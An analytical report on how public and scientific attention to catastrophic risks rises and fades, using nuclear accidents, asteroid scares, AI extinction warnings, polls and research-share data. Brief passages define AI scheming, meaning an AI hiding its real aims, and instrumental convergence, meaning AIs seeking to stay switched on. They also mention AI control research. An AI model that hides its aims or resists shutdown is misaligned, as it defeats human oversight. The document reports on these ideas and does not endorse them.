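The cycle shares a weakness with the amplification framework, because Downs did not say how long each stage should last. How quickly attention fades also depends on what one measures. Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found that a hashtag in Twitter's global top 50 stayed there for 17.5 hours on average in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. Americans buy extra flood insurance after a flood, and that increase takes about a decade to disappear. Institutions can last longer still. The safety institute that the American nuclear industry founded in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island,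 still evaluates reactors.

### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water, and part of its core melted. The average radiation dose to people living nearby was smaller than that from a chest X-ray. The governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, but about 144,000 people living within 15 miles left.

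In June 1976, 40% of Americans told Gallup that nuclear plants should cut back their operations until stricter rules were in force. In April 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, 66% did. The accident probably does not account for the whole 26-point increase, because the polls were nearly three years apart and opposition to nuclear power was already growing. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had also opened 12 days before the accident. Support for nuclear power partly recovered within months, then declined again in the 1980s. Orders for new American reactors had already collapsed in the mid-1970s as costs rose and demand for electricity slowed, although people often blame the accident for ending their construction.

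In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Soon afterwards WIN-Gallup International, a polling network separate from the American Gallup, surveyed people in 47 countries and reported that support for nuclear power had fallen from 57% to 49% overall and from 62% to 39% in Japan. However, the pollsters got the earlier figures by asking people after the accident what they had thought before it, and people do not always remember their old opinions correctly.

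Vivianne Visschers and Michael Siegrist surveyed people in Switzerland five months before the Fukushima accident and questioned the same people again after it, so they could measure how individual views changed. Acceptance of nuclear power and trust in the people responsible for it both fell. But those who had trusted them most before the accident still tended to trust them most afterwards.

Gallup found that 57% of US adults favoured nuclear energy in early March 2011, just before the Fukushima accident, and the same share did a year later. Yet in a poll taken days after the accident, seven in ten Americans said they had become more concerned about a nuclear disaster in their own country. Their concern may have faded within the year, or they may have stayed more worried without changing their minds about whether the country needs nuclear power.

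Germany reacted much more strongly, although the accident was just as far away. It took eight reactors out of service within months and closed its last ones in 2023. Even a foreign accident can prompt such a reaction when the hazard is as widely dreaded as nuclear power. Germany also already had a large anti-nuclear movement, and its government had decided only the previous autumn to keep the reactors running for longer. This fits Birkland's view that an event has more effect where an organised group is ready to use it.

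### An asteroid with a published probability

Astronomers discovered asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024 and estimated that it was 40 to 90 metres wide, large enough to destroy a city. Anyone could look up the estimated chance that it would hit Earth in December 2032. By late January 2025 that chance had passed 1%, the level at which an international network of observatories issues a formal notice. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1% on February 18, the highest ever for an asteroid of that size or larger, and had fallen to 0.004% by February 24.

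The estimated chance of impact rose before it fell, but the danger had not been growing. Suppose astronomers know only that the asteroid will cross a line 1.2 million kilometres long, and that every point on the line is equally likely. Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so if it lies on the line, the chance of a hit is about 1%. If better observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3%. The next observations halve the line again. If Earth is on the remaining half, the chance doubles to about 6%; otherwise it falls to zero. Astronomers' real calculations do not treat every point as equally likely, but their estimates follow the same pattern. A person who sees 1%, 2% and 3% in successive headlines may expect 4% next, although the most likely outcome is still that the estimate will fall sharply.

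Newspapers around the world reported the rising figures, then largely dropped the story once the risk had gone. Pollsters do not seem to have asked the public the same question before, during and after those four weeks, so it is hard to tell how many people were worried rather than curious. Later in 2025 astronomers estimated that the asteroid had about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon. That was higher than the peak figure for Earth but got far less coverage, presumably because a hit on the Moon would kill nobody.

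An asteroid's size and chance of impact do not fully determine how much news coverage it gets. On December 27, 2004, the estimated chance that the large asteroid Apophis would hit Earth in 2029 reached 2.7%. The Indian Ocean tsunami had killed more than 220,000 people the day before, which left little room in the news for a possible asteroid collision. Astronomers ruled out the 2029 impact before the end of 2004.

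No observation of this kind can settle how large the risk from AI is. Nobody publishes an agreed probability, and no institution has to issue a notice when the probability passes 1%. Public warnings have come from individuals instead, and their audience has to judge the person giving the warning as well as the warning itself.

### The warnings of 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did hundreds of researchers. It was the most prominent of many warnings that spring. An open letter in March had called for a pause in AI development, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had left Google in May to speak freely about the danger.

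Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed 2,407 American adults on June 2 and 3, a few days after the statement appeared. It repeated a question from its April survey about how much people worried about AI's negative effects in their daily lives. The share who did not worry at all fell from 27% to 24%, and the share who worried "a fair amount" rose from 21% to 24%. A randomly chosen respondent from June had a 52% chance of being more worried than one from April, where 50% would mean no difference. The change was small enough to be due to chance.

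Most people agreed with the statement but did not become much more worried. After reading it, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed, but 68% said they worried about AI only a little or not at all. The survey may have missed some effects, though. The question about worry concerned daily life, and a person can fear extinction without expecting AI to disrupt her daily life. The April survey also followed the open letter, which might already have raised worry before the first measurement.

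Rethink Priorities could not make a similar comparison for beliefs about extinction, because it changed the question. In April, respondents chose a phrase from a scale, and 66% thought extinction from AI "not at all likely". In June, they gave a percentage for the period up to 2100. The median answer was 15%, the average was 26%, and the most common was around 1%. Most of the difference between the two surveys probably came from the change in format rather than from the statement.

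Internet searches also suggest that the warnings of 2023 reached few people deeply. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the open letter, the statement and the summit at Bletchley Park. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on young people who had killed themselves after confiding in chatbots. These data call for some caution because Google reports searches relative to the highest point on a chart, so a single large spike can make everything else look like zero.

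Concern about extinction seems to have fallen between 2023 and late 2024. In 2023, YouGov found that 46% of American adult citizens were concerned about AI ending the human race (18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned). In a late 2024 YouGov survey reported by MarketingProfs, 36% of adults were concerned. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, March 2026) says that people had started using AI for work, school and children's parties and "just stopped talking about the end of the world".

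This resembles Downs's cycle, except that the public seems to have lost interest without first working out what a solution would cost. But concern in YouGov's figures had begun rising again before that March, and YouGov reported the rise in 2025, so public discussion may have declined for longer than concern did.

### September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, and he accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Others inside and outside the industry had already raised the same concerns, according to PBS News' *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

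Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on aligning AI with human intentions, then publicly backed Coxon. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10% and said that Anthropic had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control. Two other safety researchers at the company also supported Coxon's account.

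PBS News Hour opened its September 9 programme with the story. Coxon's post had more than 70 million views on X at the time, and Forlini (2026) put the number above 150 million by the afternoon of September 10. By then, Fox News had interviewed Coxon and politicians had begun responding. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, was working on legislation to pause AI development, and a former Treasury minister in Britain called for an international treaty.

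Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's post with posts about two earlier resignations. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 made a similar complaint and drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", and his post drew about a million views in two days. Coxon's post had about 25 times as many views as Leike's and 150 times as many as Sharma's.

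X counts a view each time it displays a post, so one person can account for several views, and many viewers will have scrolled past without reading. Lichtenberg mistakenly treats the views as 100 million accounts. The same flaw affects all three counts and is unlikely to explain such large differences between them, so they are more reliable for comparing the size of the three episodes than for estimating how many people read the posts.

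Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the audience had changed. Americans had turned against data centers in February and March 2026, and by September more than 70% opposed one in their area. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), much of the backlash against AI before Coxon's post had been about jobs, fake images, power bills and data centers. People who already disliked the industry may have been more likely to believe it was endangering them.

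The messenger may have mattered too. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. When those leaders warn of catastrophe while spending billions on faster development, critics can dismiss the warning as hypocrisy or marketing. That charge is harder to make against someone who has just quit his job, but this cannot explain why Coxon reached so many more people than Leike and Sharma, who had also quit. Hubinger's support is a more likely explanation, because he was still working at Anthropic and gave a numerical estimate of the danger.

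Hubinger's 10% was a personal judgement about something without precedent, whereas NASA calculated its 3.1% for the asteroid from measured positions. Axios points out that researchers often use figures like Hubinger's to express great uncertainty, but people outside the laboratories heard this one as they would hear a safety chief at Boeing give the next aircraft a one-in-ten chance of disaster.

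Luck may also explain some of the difference. In 1999, the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how a belief can spread through an "availability cascade", in which hearing a claim more often makes it seem more plausible, so more people repeat it. A cascade can spread true claims as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence for or against what he said.

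An experiment with pop songs shows how much chance can matter once people see what others have chosen. In a study that Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006, 14,341 people could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants were divided into eight groups and saw how often earlier participants in their own group had downloaded each song. One song came first in one group and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but success was otherwise hard to predict. Warnings about AI differ from songs, but X also displays how often people have shared and liked a post. Sharma's post might have been the famous one if a few influential accounts had noticed it first.

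Coxon's post fits the amplification framework well, because colleagues, broadcasters and senators each passed it on with a new meaning. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, turned it into a story about "AI hysteria" and a push for regulation. But the framework would have fitted Sharma's post just as well, and nobody could have used it in February to predict that his warning would fade and Coxon's would not.

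### Whether the attention lasted

News coverage of AI had become less positive by September. Doglu summarises a study by Carma, the media-monitoring company, of 3,481 articles published from July to September in 44 countries and other markets. The share of positive articles fell from 47% in the first half of the year to 32%, and in September expressions of fear outnumbered those of excitement for the first time, by 38% to 32%. The study cannot separate the effect of Coxon's resignation from that of the Hugging Face breach in July. It also measured the tone of articles rather than how many were published.

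Carma's figures suggest that press coverage moved mostly from enthusiasm to a mixture of enthusiasm and doubt. They do not show that the press turned hostile. Balanced articles rose from 12% to 32% over the same period. If all the articles that were neither positive nor balanced were negative, negative coverage fell from 41% to 36%.

Polls conflict on whether public opinion changed. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a survey from September 18 to 21 in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans said the risks of AI were very serious. But answers hardly changed when Quinnipiac asked whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In March, 55% said more harm, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), compared with 53% in late September, a difference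 well within the margin of error.

The big change in Quinnipiac's results came earlier, with a rise of 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026. Americans' views of AI worsened during that year without any warning on the scale of Coxon's. Their views then held steady through Coxon's warning, the most prominent so far. As in 2023, the question was about daily life, so it could have missed a rise in fear of extinction. Still, if Coxon had made people feel worse about AI in general, the answers should have shown some of that change.

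The table compares the surveys around two nuclear accidents and two warnings about AI.

| Event | Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Reactors should cut back until rules are stricter | 40% (June 1976) | 66% (April 1979) |
| Fukushima, March 2011 | Favour nuclear energy (United States) | 57% (March 2011) | 57% (March 2012) |
| Center for AI Safety statement, May 2023 | Not at all worried about AI in daily life | 27% (April) | 24% (June) |
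| Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March) | 53% (September) |

Only the accident in the respondents' own country was followed by a large change. The intervals and questions differ too much to prove that accidents change public attention while warnings don't. A survey taken a week after Fukushima might also have shown a change that had disappeared a year later.

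Over a longer period, fear that AI will end humanity has risen mainly among American liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who are concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. One post cannot explain a change spread over three years, but the change suggests that the political split Kahan's theory predicts may have begun, and that it may involve extinction as well as chatbot bias.

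In Britain, too, politicians were more alarmed than voters. Robbins (2026) wrote in *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now* on September 20 that his friends had begun to talk as if the end were near, so he checked whether the wider public felt the same. AI had not featured in the Ipsos Issues Index, in which Britons name the country's problems without prompting. Robbins thinks the apocalypse is a concern of elites. But he checked only 12 days after Coxon's post, which may have been too early for a regular survey to show a change.

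The evidence for December is thinner. At the end of November, a rumour spread that unreleased AI research had broken RSA, a form of encryption that protects much of online banking. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes how it travelled from social media to local television within hours, while people online told each other to fill water jugs and print their documents. Fear of an immediate collapse passed within a day, but in the first week of December commentators were still arguing about AI panics and who profits from them.

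The public was therefore still easily alarmed by AI three months after Coxon resigned. But the new alarm was about a different danger, so it does not show that people had kept thinking about extinction in the meantime. Showing that would require weekly counts of searches or articles about extinction from September to December. View counts from the first two days are not enough, since most people may have stopped thinking about even a post with 150 million views by the following week.

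### Testing messages about AI

If the same warning can reach a million people or 150 million, campaigners cannot rely on it being noticed, but they can choose what to warn about. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for the Seismic Foundation and two other organisations that want more public engagement with AI risk, tested whether extinction is a good subject for warnings. On October 20 and 21, 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans online about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

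Each participant answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly selected messages, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. Participants therefore saw each message about three times, alongside different messages. This method makes people choose between messages, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they might rate them all as important.

Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst of the six themes in most demographic groups, and it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. These results are less uniform than the paper's abstract, which describes existential risk as the worst theme in every group.

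Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. Their design cannot fully support this advice. It ranks messages against each other, so the last-placed message might still persuade many people, and the first might persuade hardly anyone. The researchers had no control group that saw no messages, and they did not measure whether participants changed their views or later signed a petition. Three messages per theme is also a small sample. One odd message about a chatbot therapist pulled down the average for mental health, and unlucky wording could have done the same to existential risk.

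One proposed explanation is that reminders of death make people defensive, so they reject the message. This idea comes from terror management theory, which psychologists developed in the 1980s. The theory's best-known prediction is that people who think about their own death will defend their worldview more strongly, but a joint test by 21 laboratories, published in 2022, did not find this effect. Another possible explanation is that people may find jobs and children more familiar.

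The response to Coxon, almost a year later, shows that a message about extinction can draw enormous attention in the right circumstances. This does not refute the experiment, because Trippenbach and colleagues were interested in what makes people act, and reading a post takes little effort. They had already acknowledged that blunt warnings attract notice, but argued that people then dismiss them.

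A study at Harvard University looked at whether hearing a long argument for extinction risk can change people's beliefs. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a public talk on March 11, 2026, at which they were the two people on stage. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he had co-written. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, moderated the discussion and put objections to him.

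An audience heard 13 minutes of argument, 35 minutes of discussion and a short round of questions. Before and after the session, they estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming nobody did much to restrain AI companies. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

That rise in the median overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each range as its value. The median moved up by one range, the smallest possible increase. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 54 stayed in the same range, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

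Overall, the more people already knew about the subject, the less they changed their estimates, a pattern unlikely to be due to chance. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about it, 9 gave a higher estimate afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and 2 lowered it. Ten experts are too few to show that expertise makes people resistant to the argument.

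People who attend a talk with that title are not typical. Before it began, 93% of the 89 already agreed that the risk should be a global priority, compared with 59% of American adults in the Rethink Priorities survey in 2023. AI researchers who answered a similar question about probability in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The study also had no control group. Some of the audience may have raised their estimates because they could guess what the speaker wanted, though they answered anonymously. Another 40 people completed the first survey but not the second, and they may have been less impressed by the talk.

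Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines about extinction are stronger evidence that messages can change beliefs, because participants were randomly assigned the headlines they read. But like Kestin and Soares, Hoes and Gilardi measured the effect immediately and did not question the same people again weeks later, after other news had drawn their attention.

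## How scientists divide their attention among risks

Published papers are the easiest record of how scientists spend their limited time. In 2013 Nick Bostrom charted how many academic papers a database listed on four subjects, and human extinction had fewer than dung beetles, *Star Trek* or zinc oxalate. Popular Science's *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity* called his complaint about this wrong-headed, arguing that somebody will devote a lifetime to any topic that exists.

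*Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?* repeated the comparison on Google Scholar in February 2019, for work published since 2018. "Dung beetles" had 1,830 results and "human extinction" had 449. Adding "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" raised the extinction count to 940, and adding natural threats such as supervolcanoes raised it to 1,180. Leaving out entries that were only citations cut the dung beetle count to 1,080, which put human extinction ahead. But many of the extinction results had nothing to do with existential risk, whereas the beetle papers sampled were about beetles.

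These counts measure how often certain words appear, not how much work people do. Someone who develops vaccines against pandemic flu may lower the risk of extinction without using that phrase, and much government work on disasters never appears in a journal.

### The share of AI research devoted to safety

Researchers can now have a language model classify papers from their abstracts, which avoids some of the problems with keyword searches. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* did this for 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences. The share about AI safety rose from 0.3% in 2019 (nine papers) to 6.1% in 2025 and 8.3% in 2026, with one of the three conferences still to come that year. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, covered ten conferences, including some on language processing and ethics, and found a rise from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025.

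In both datasets, the share more than doubled between 2023 and 2024. The warnings of 2023 may have drawn researchers in, but ChatGPT had also just given them a powerful new kind of system to study.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University gets a different result with a broader definition, which includes almost anything that people commonly link to AI safety. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of all AI research, and reports growth of 312% over the period. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* includes algorithmic fairness and gender bias among the themes.

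Although ETO's definition is broader, its figure is lower than Silva's 6.4% because it covers earlier years and all AI research, not just the leading conferences. At the three machine-learning conferences, safety's share from 2019 to 2023 was just under 1% by the narrower definition, or half of ETO's figure.

Silva's data show the effect of the definition more cleanly, because the papers and the years stay the same.

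| What counts as safety | Papers, 2020–2025 | Share of all 69,290 |
|---|---|---|
| Only AI control, scheming, dangerous-capability tests and biological risk | 28 | 0.04% |
| All research on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable AI | 2,182 | 3.1% |
| The same, plus AI ethics | 6,408 | 9.2% |

"Control" here means preventing an AI from doing harm even if it tries to, and "scheming" means an AI hiding its real aims. Silva concludes from the first row that research on catastrophic risk is nearly absent, which is probably too strong. The classifier gave each paper one main topic, and the largest topic, with 761 papers, was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Some of that work could help people detect a scheming AI. But much of it has no particular connection to catastrophe, so the second row overstates attention to catastrophic risk.

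Results also differ between classifiers. The same four topics make up 101 of the 2,328 safety papers in the three-conference dataset, or 4.3%, compared with 1.3% in Silva's. Including papers from 2026 may explain some of that gap. Both datasets leave out workshops and blog posts, where much safety research appears.

Safety papers outnumbered ethics papers for the first time in 2025, by 1,282 to 1,213. There is little sign that safety displaced ethics overall, since ethics kept a fairly steady 5% to 7% of all papers while safety grew. Silva objects that none of the 2,182 safety papers names Black communities in its abstract, and concludes that the field's idea of catastrophe leaves out harms that people already suffer. Safety and ethics researchers rarely work together, and Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that over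 80% of collaborations stay within one field or the other.

Comparisons of staff and money are rougher. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety and about 500 on related policy, governance and advocacy. By comparison, more than 165,000 people wrote or co-wrote AI papers in one online repository between 2020 and early 2024. Many of them are students or only use AI as a tool, so the true ratio is less extreme.

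Philanthropists have given hundreds of millions of dollars to institutions that study existential risk, according to *Democratising Risk*. Companies worldwide invested about $250 billion in AI in 2024 alone. This comparison leaves out AI companies' own spending on safety, which they generally do not publish.

### What researchers are rewarded for

A student who wants to study dung beetles can buy traps, follow a professor to a national park and start collecting. According to the 2019 recount, a student interested in human extinction has few courses to take, few lists of open questions and few reliable methods. Someone who needs publishable results within a few years has good reason to study dung beetles, even if extinction seems more important.

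Bostrom suggested in 2013 that new money for existential risk might go mostly to smaller risks that established disciplines could study with familiar methods. Silva's data partly support this. About 94% of safety papers rely on automated scores, while about 1% draw on studies of people and 0.8% on systems in use. An automated test gives a number quickly, and reviewers can compare it with the numbers in other papers. But researchers may also use these methods because they have nothing better. Nobody can observe an AI takeover, and until recently no model was capable enough for tests of scheming to be very informative.

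*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) classed 20% of corporate papers on generative AI as safety and reliability research, compared with 14% of academic ones. The corporate work concentrated on testing and alignment, which also help to make products that customers like, and gave low priority to risks that appear after release. Companies choose what to publish, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the most capable systems as the least transparent. If companies publish their safety work but keep their capabilities work secret, the 20% figure overstates the share of their research devoted to safety.

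Grants also influence what researchers study. Of the safety papers from the three machine-learning conferences, 120 credit the foundation Open Philanthropy, while only 10 credit the next most frequently credited philanthropic funder. A change in Open Philanthropy's priorities could therefore affect a good deal of the field, though less than it once would have. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with only 150 of 954 in 2026. Most of the growth has come from researchers outside the original community.

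Reviewers can discourage unusual projects even when they mean to be fair. Kevin Boudreau and colleagues asked 142 medical researchers to score 15 short grant proposals, and reported in 2016 that the more novel proposals tended to get lower scores. Some of these proposals may have deserved their lower scores, since new ideas often fail. But anyone proposing research on an unprecedented catastrophe can expect the same difficulty, and may also worry about looking foolish.

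### Asteroids and recombinant DNA

Astronomers who warned about asteroid impacts in the 1980s complained of a "giggle factor". Evidence of the danger was already growing. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and two colleagues had argued that an impact killed the dinosaurs, and geologists were identifying more craters on Earth. In 1992 a NASA workshop proposed the Spaceguard Survey, named after a project in an Arthur C. Clarke novel. It would use six telescopes to search for dangerous asteroids and cost about $50 million plus $10 million a year.

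In July 1994 the fragments of comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left dark marks, some as wide as Earth, that amateurs could see through small telescopes. Four years later NASA set a goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across within a decade, and it met that goal a few years late.

The comet gave astronomers a focusing event that hurt nobody. The problem of finding dangerous asteroids also suited their profession. They could estimate the danger from craters and orbits, they could report every new asteroid as a result, and the search had a clear end point. No industry stood to lose money if they succeeded.

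Molecular biologists took the possible dangers of recombinant DNA seriously before any accident had happened. The technique joins DNA from different organisms, and some biologists feared that it might create a new disease. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to suspend certain experiments, although nobody could calculate the risk. About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California the following February, with lawyers and journalists present. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for the experiments that seemed more dangerous. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder, issued rules for its grant holders in 1976 and later relaxed them as the research continued without a disaster.

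Leaders of the field raised the alarm at Asilomar, so they were harder to dismiss as cranks. The pause in experiments lasted only months, relatively few laboratories could do the work, and many of them depended on the same funder. The scientists also had a selfish reason to act, since they hoped to avoid stricter laws written by politicians. Critics have complained that they kept the agenda narrow by leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings.

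Some of the best-known warnings about AI came from leaders of the field, as they did at Asilomar. But Stanford HAI reports that industry now makes over 90% of notable AI models, so no public funder could enforce rules through grant conditions alone. AI safety researchers also lack a record of past impacts like the one asteroid researchers use to estimate danger, so they have often asked one another how large the risk is.

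### What AI researchers say about extinction

For the most cited survey, from 2023, the research group AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. Respondents to one question estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kestin and Soares, who adapted this question for their Harvard audience, give the median of the 1,321 answers as 5% and the mean as 16.2%. A minority with very high answers pulled the mean up. An expected loss calculated from the mean is more than three times as large as one calculated from the median.

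AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to one of three versions of the question. A version limited to the next hundred years also had a median of 5%. The third, which asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control AI, had a median of 10%. Taken literally, these answers are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* treats the similar medians as a sign that the result is robust. The similarity could also mean that many respondents chose 5% as a convenient small number and paid little attention to the details.

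Only 15% of the people contacted took part. If everyone else thought the chance was below 1%, the median for the whole group would also be below 1%, so response bias could be very large. AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that it was. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, respondents were paid, and 95% of those who answered a first question reached the end. Most tellingly, people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and so are unlikely to have joined out of passion for the subject, also gave a median of 5%.

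That evidence makes it unlikely that the sample was heavily biased towards worried people, but it does not show that the 5% is a good forecast. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who doubts that most respondents carried out a careful risk analysis. Respondents who had barely thought about the subject before gave the same median as everyone else, which somewhat supports his doubt. The survey is better evidence that concern extends beyond a small group of campaigners than of how likely extinction is.

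In summer 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked 4,260 researchers who had published AI papers what one thing worried them most, and let them answer in their own words (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). They deliberately avoided asking for probabilities because, in their view, such questions treat researchers as if they could see the future and hide how uncertain they are.

Respondents most often named malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control, which may include some fear of catastrophe. In response to a separate question, 87% said that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks.

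Like the public, many researchers express some concern about extinction when asked about it in a survey, but very few mention it unprompted. O'Donovan and colleagues offer the 3% figure as a corrective to the focus on extinction, but a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can still worry more about misinformation because she sees it every day.

Response bias may affect this survey more than the earlier one. O'Donovan and colleagues report a 7.6% response rate, but that includes everyone who started the survey. They analysed 4,260 responses from 99,516 invitations, a rate of about 4%.

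Newer surveys of researchers have not replaced the 2023 figure. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, but people can support that policy for reasons other than extinction. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the 2023 question to 241 language models and compared their answers with the researchers' answers. The models learned from human writing, so their answers are not independent evidence. AI has also changed too much since 2023 for that year's survey to be a reliable guide to what researchers think now.

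### Why experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and found two clusters of beliefs. People in one cluster see AI as a tool that its users can control, while those in the other expect it to become an agent that users can't control. The table gives average agreement with four of Field's statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI here means AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

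| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (last row), which is more agreement than the public argument would suggest. But 43% also thought people overstate those risks. A person can reasonably hold both views. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1% may find an estimate of 50% absurd and still want somebody to work on the problem.

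Field also found that the least concerned experts knew the least about safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Field suggests that better explanations of such concepts would help. However, experts who find the subject far-fetched have little reason to read about it, so their doubts may explain why they know so little. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most from a fellowship programme to which Field belonged.

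In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics argue for about eight weeks. Afterwards the worried group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at around 20%, and the sceptics at around 0.1%, even though each side understood the other's arguments fairly well. The disagreement seems to have come mostly from different underlying expectations about how fast the world changes and how much evidence an extraordinary claim needs, rather than from the sceptics lacking information.

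### When a safety argument may be wrong

Estimates of the risk from physics experiments are very much lower than those for AI, but a similar question arises about how far to trust them. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a safety report gives the probability of harm only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The full probability is

P(harm) = P(harm | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

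where the vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw, in which case the chance of disaster would be 1 in 1,000. The first term is then about one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

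Ord and colleagues give evidence that serious flaws are at least that common. Journals retract only about six in 100,000 biomedical papers, but by one model's estimate they would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Physicists make large mistakes too. In 1954 the designers of the American Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The yield was 15 megatons because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

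Particle colliders are the main test case. Critics feared that collisions might create a black hole, cause empty space to collapse into a different state, or produce "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the Earth into the same kind of matter. The standard reply is that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years, often at higher energies, without destroying the Moon or the stars.

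An influential analysis estimated that the collider that opened at Brookhaven, New York, in 2000 had a chance below two in a billion per year of causing a strangelet disaster. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

The safety case had a gap. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Bostrom noted that Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody could have survived to observe its destruction. They repaired the argument with evidence about when planets formed and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so the experiment had been even safer than the original report said.

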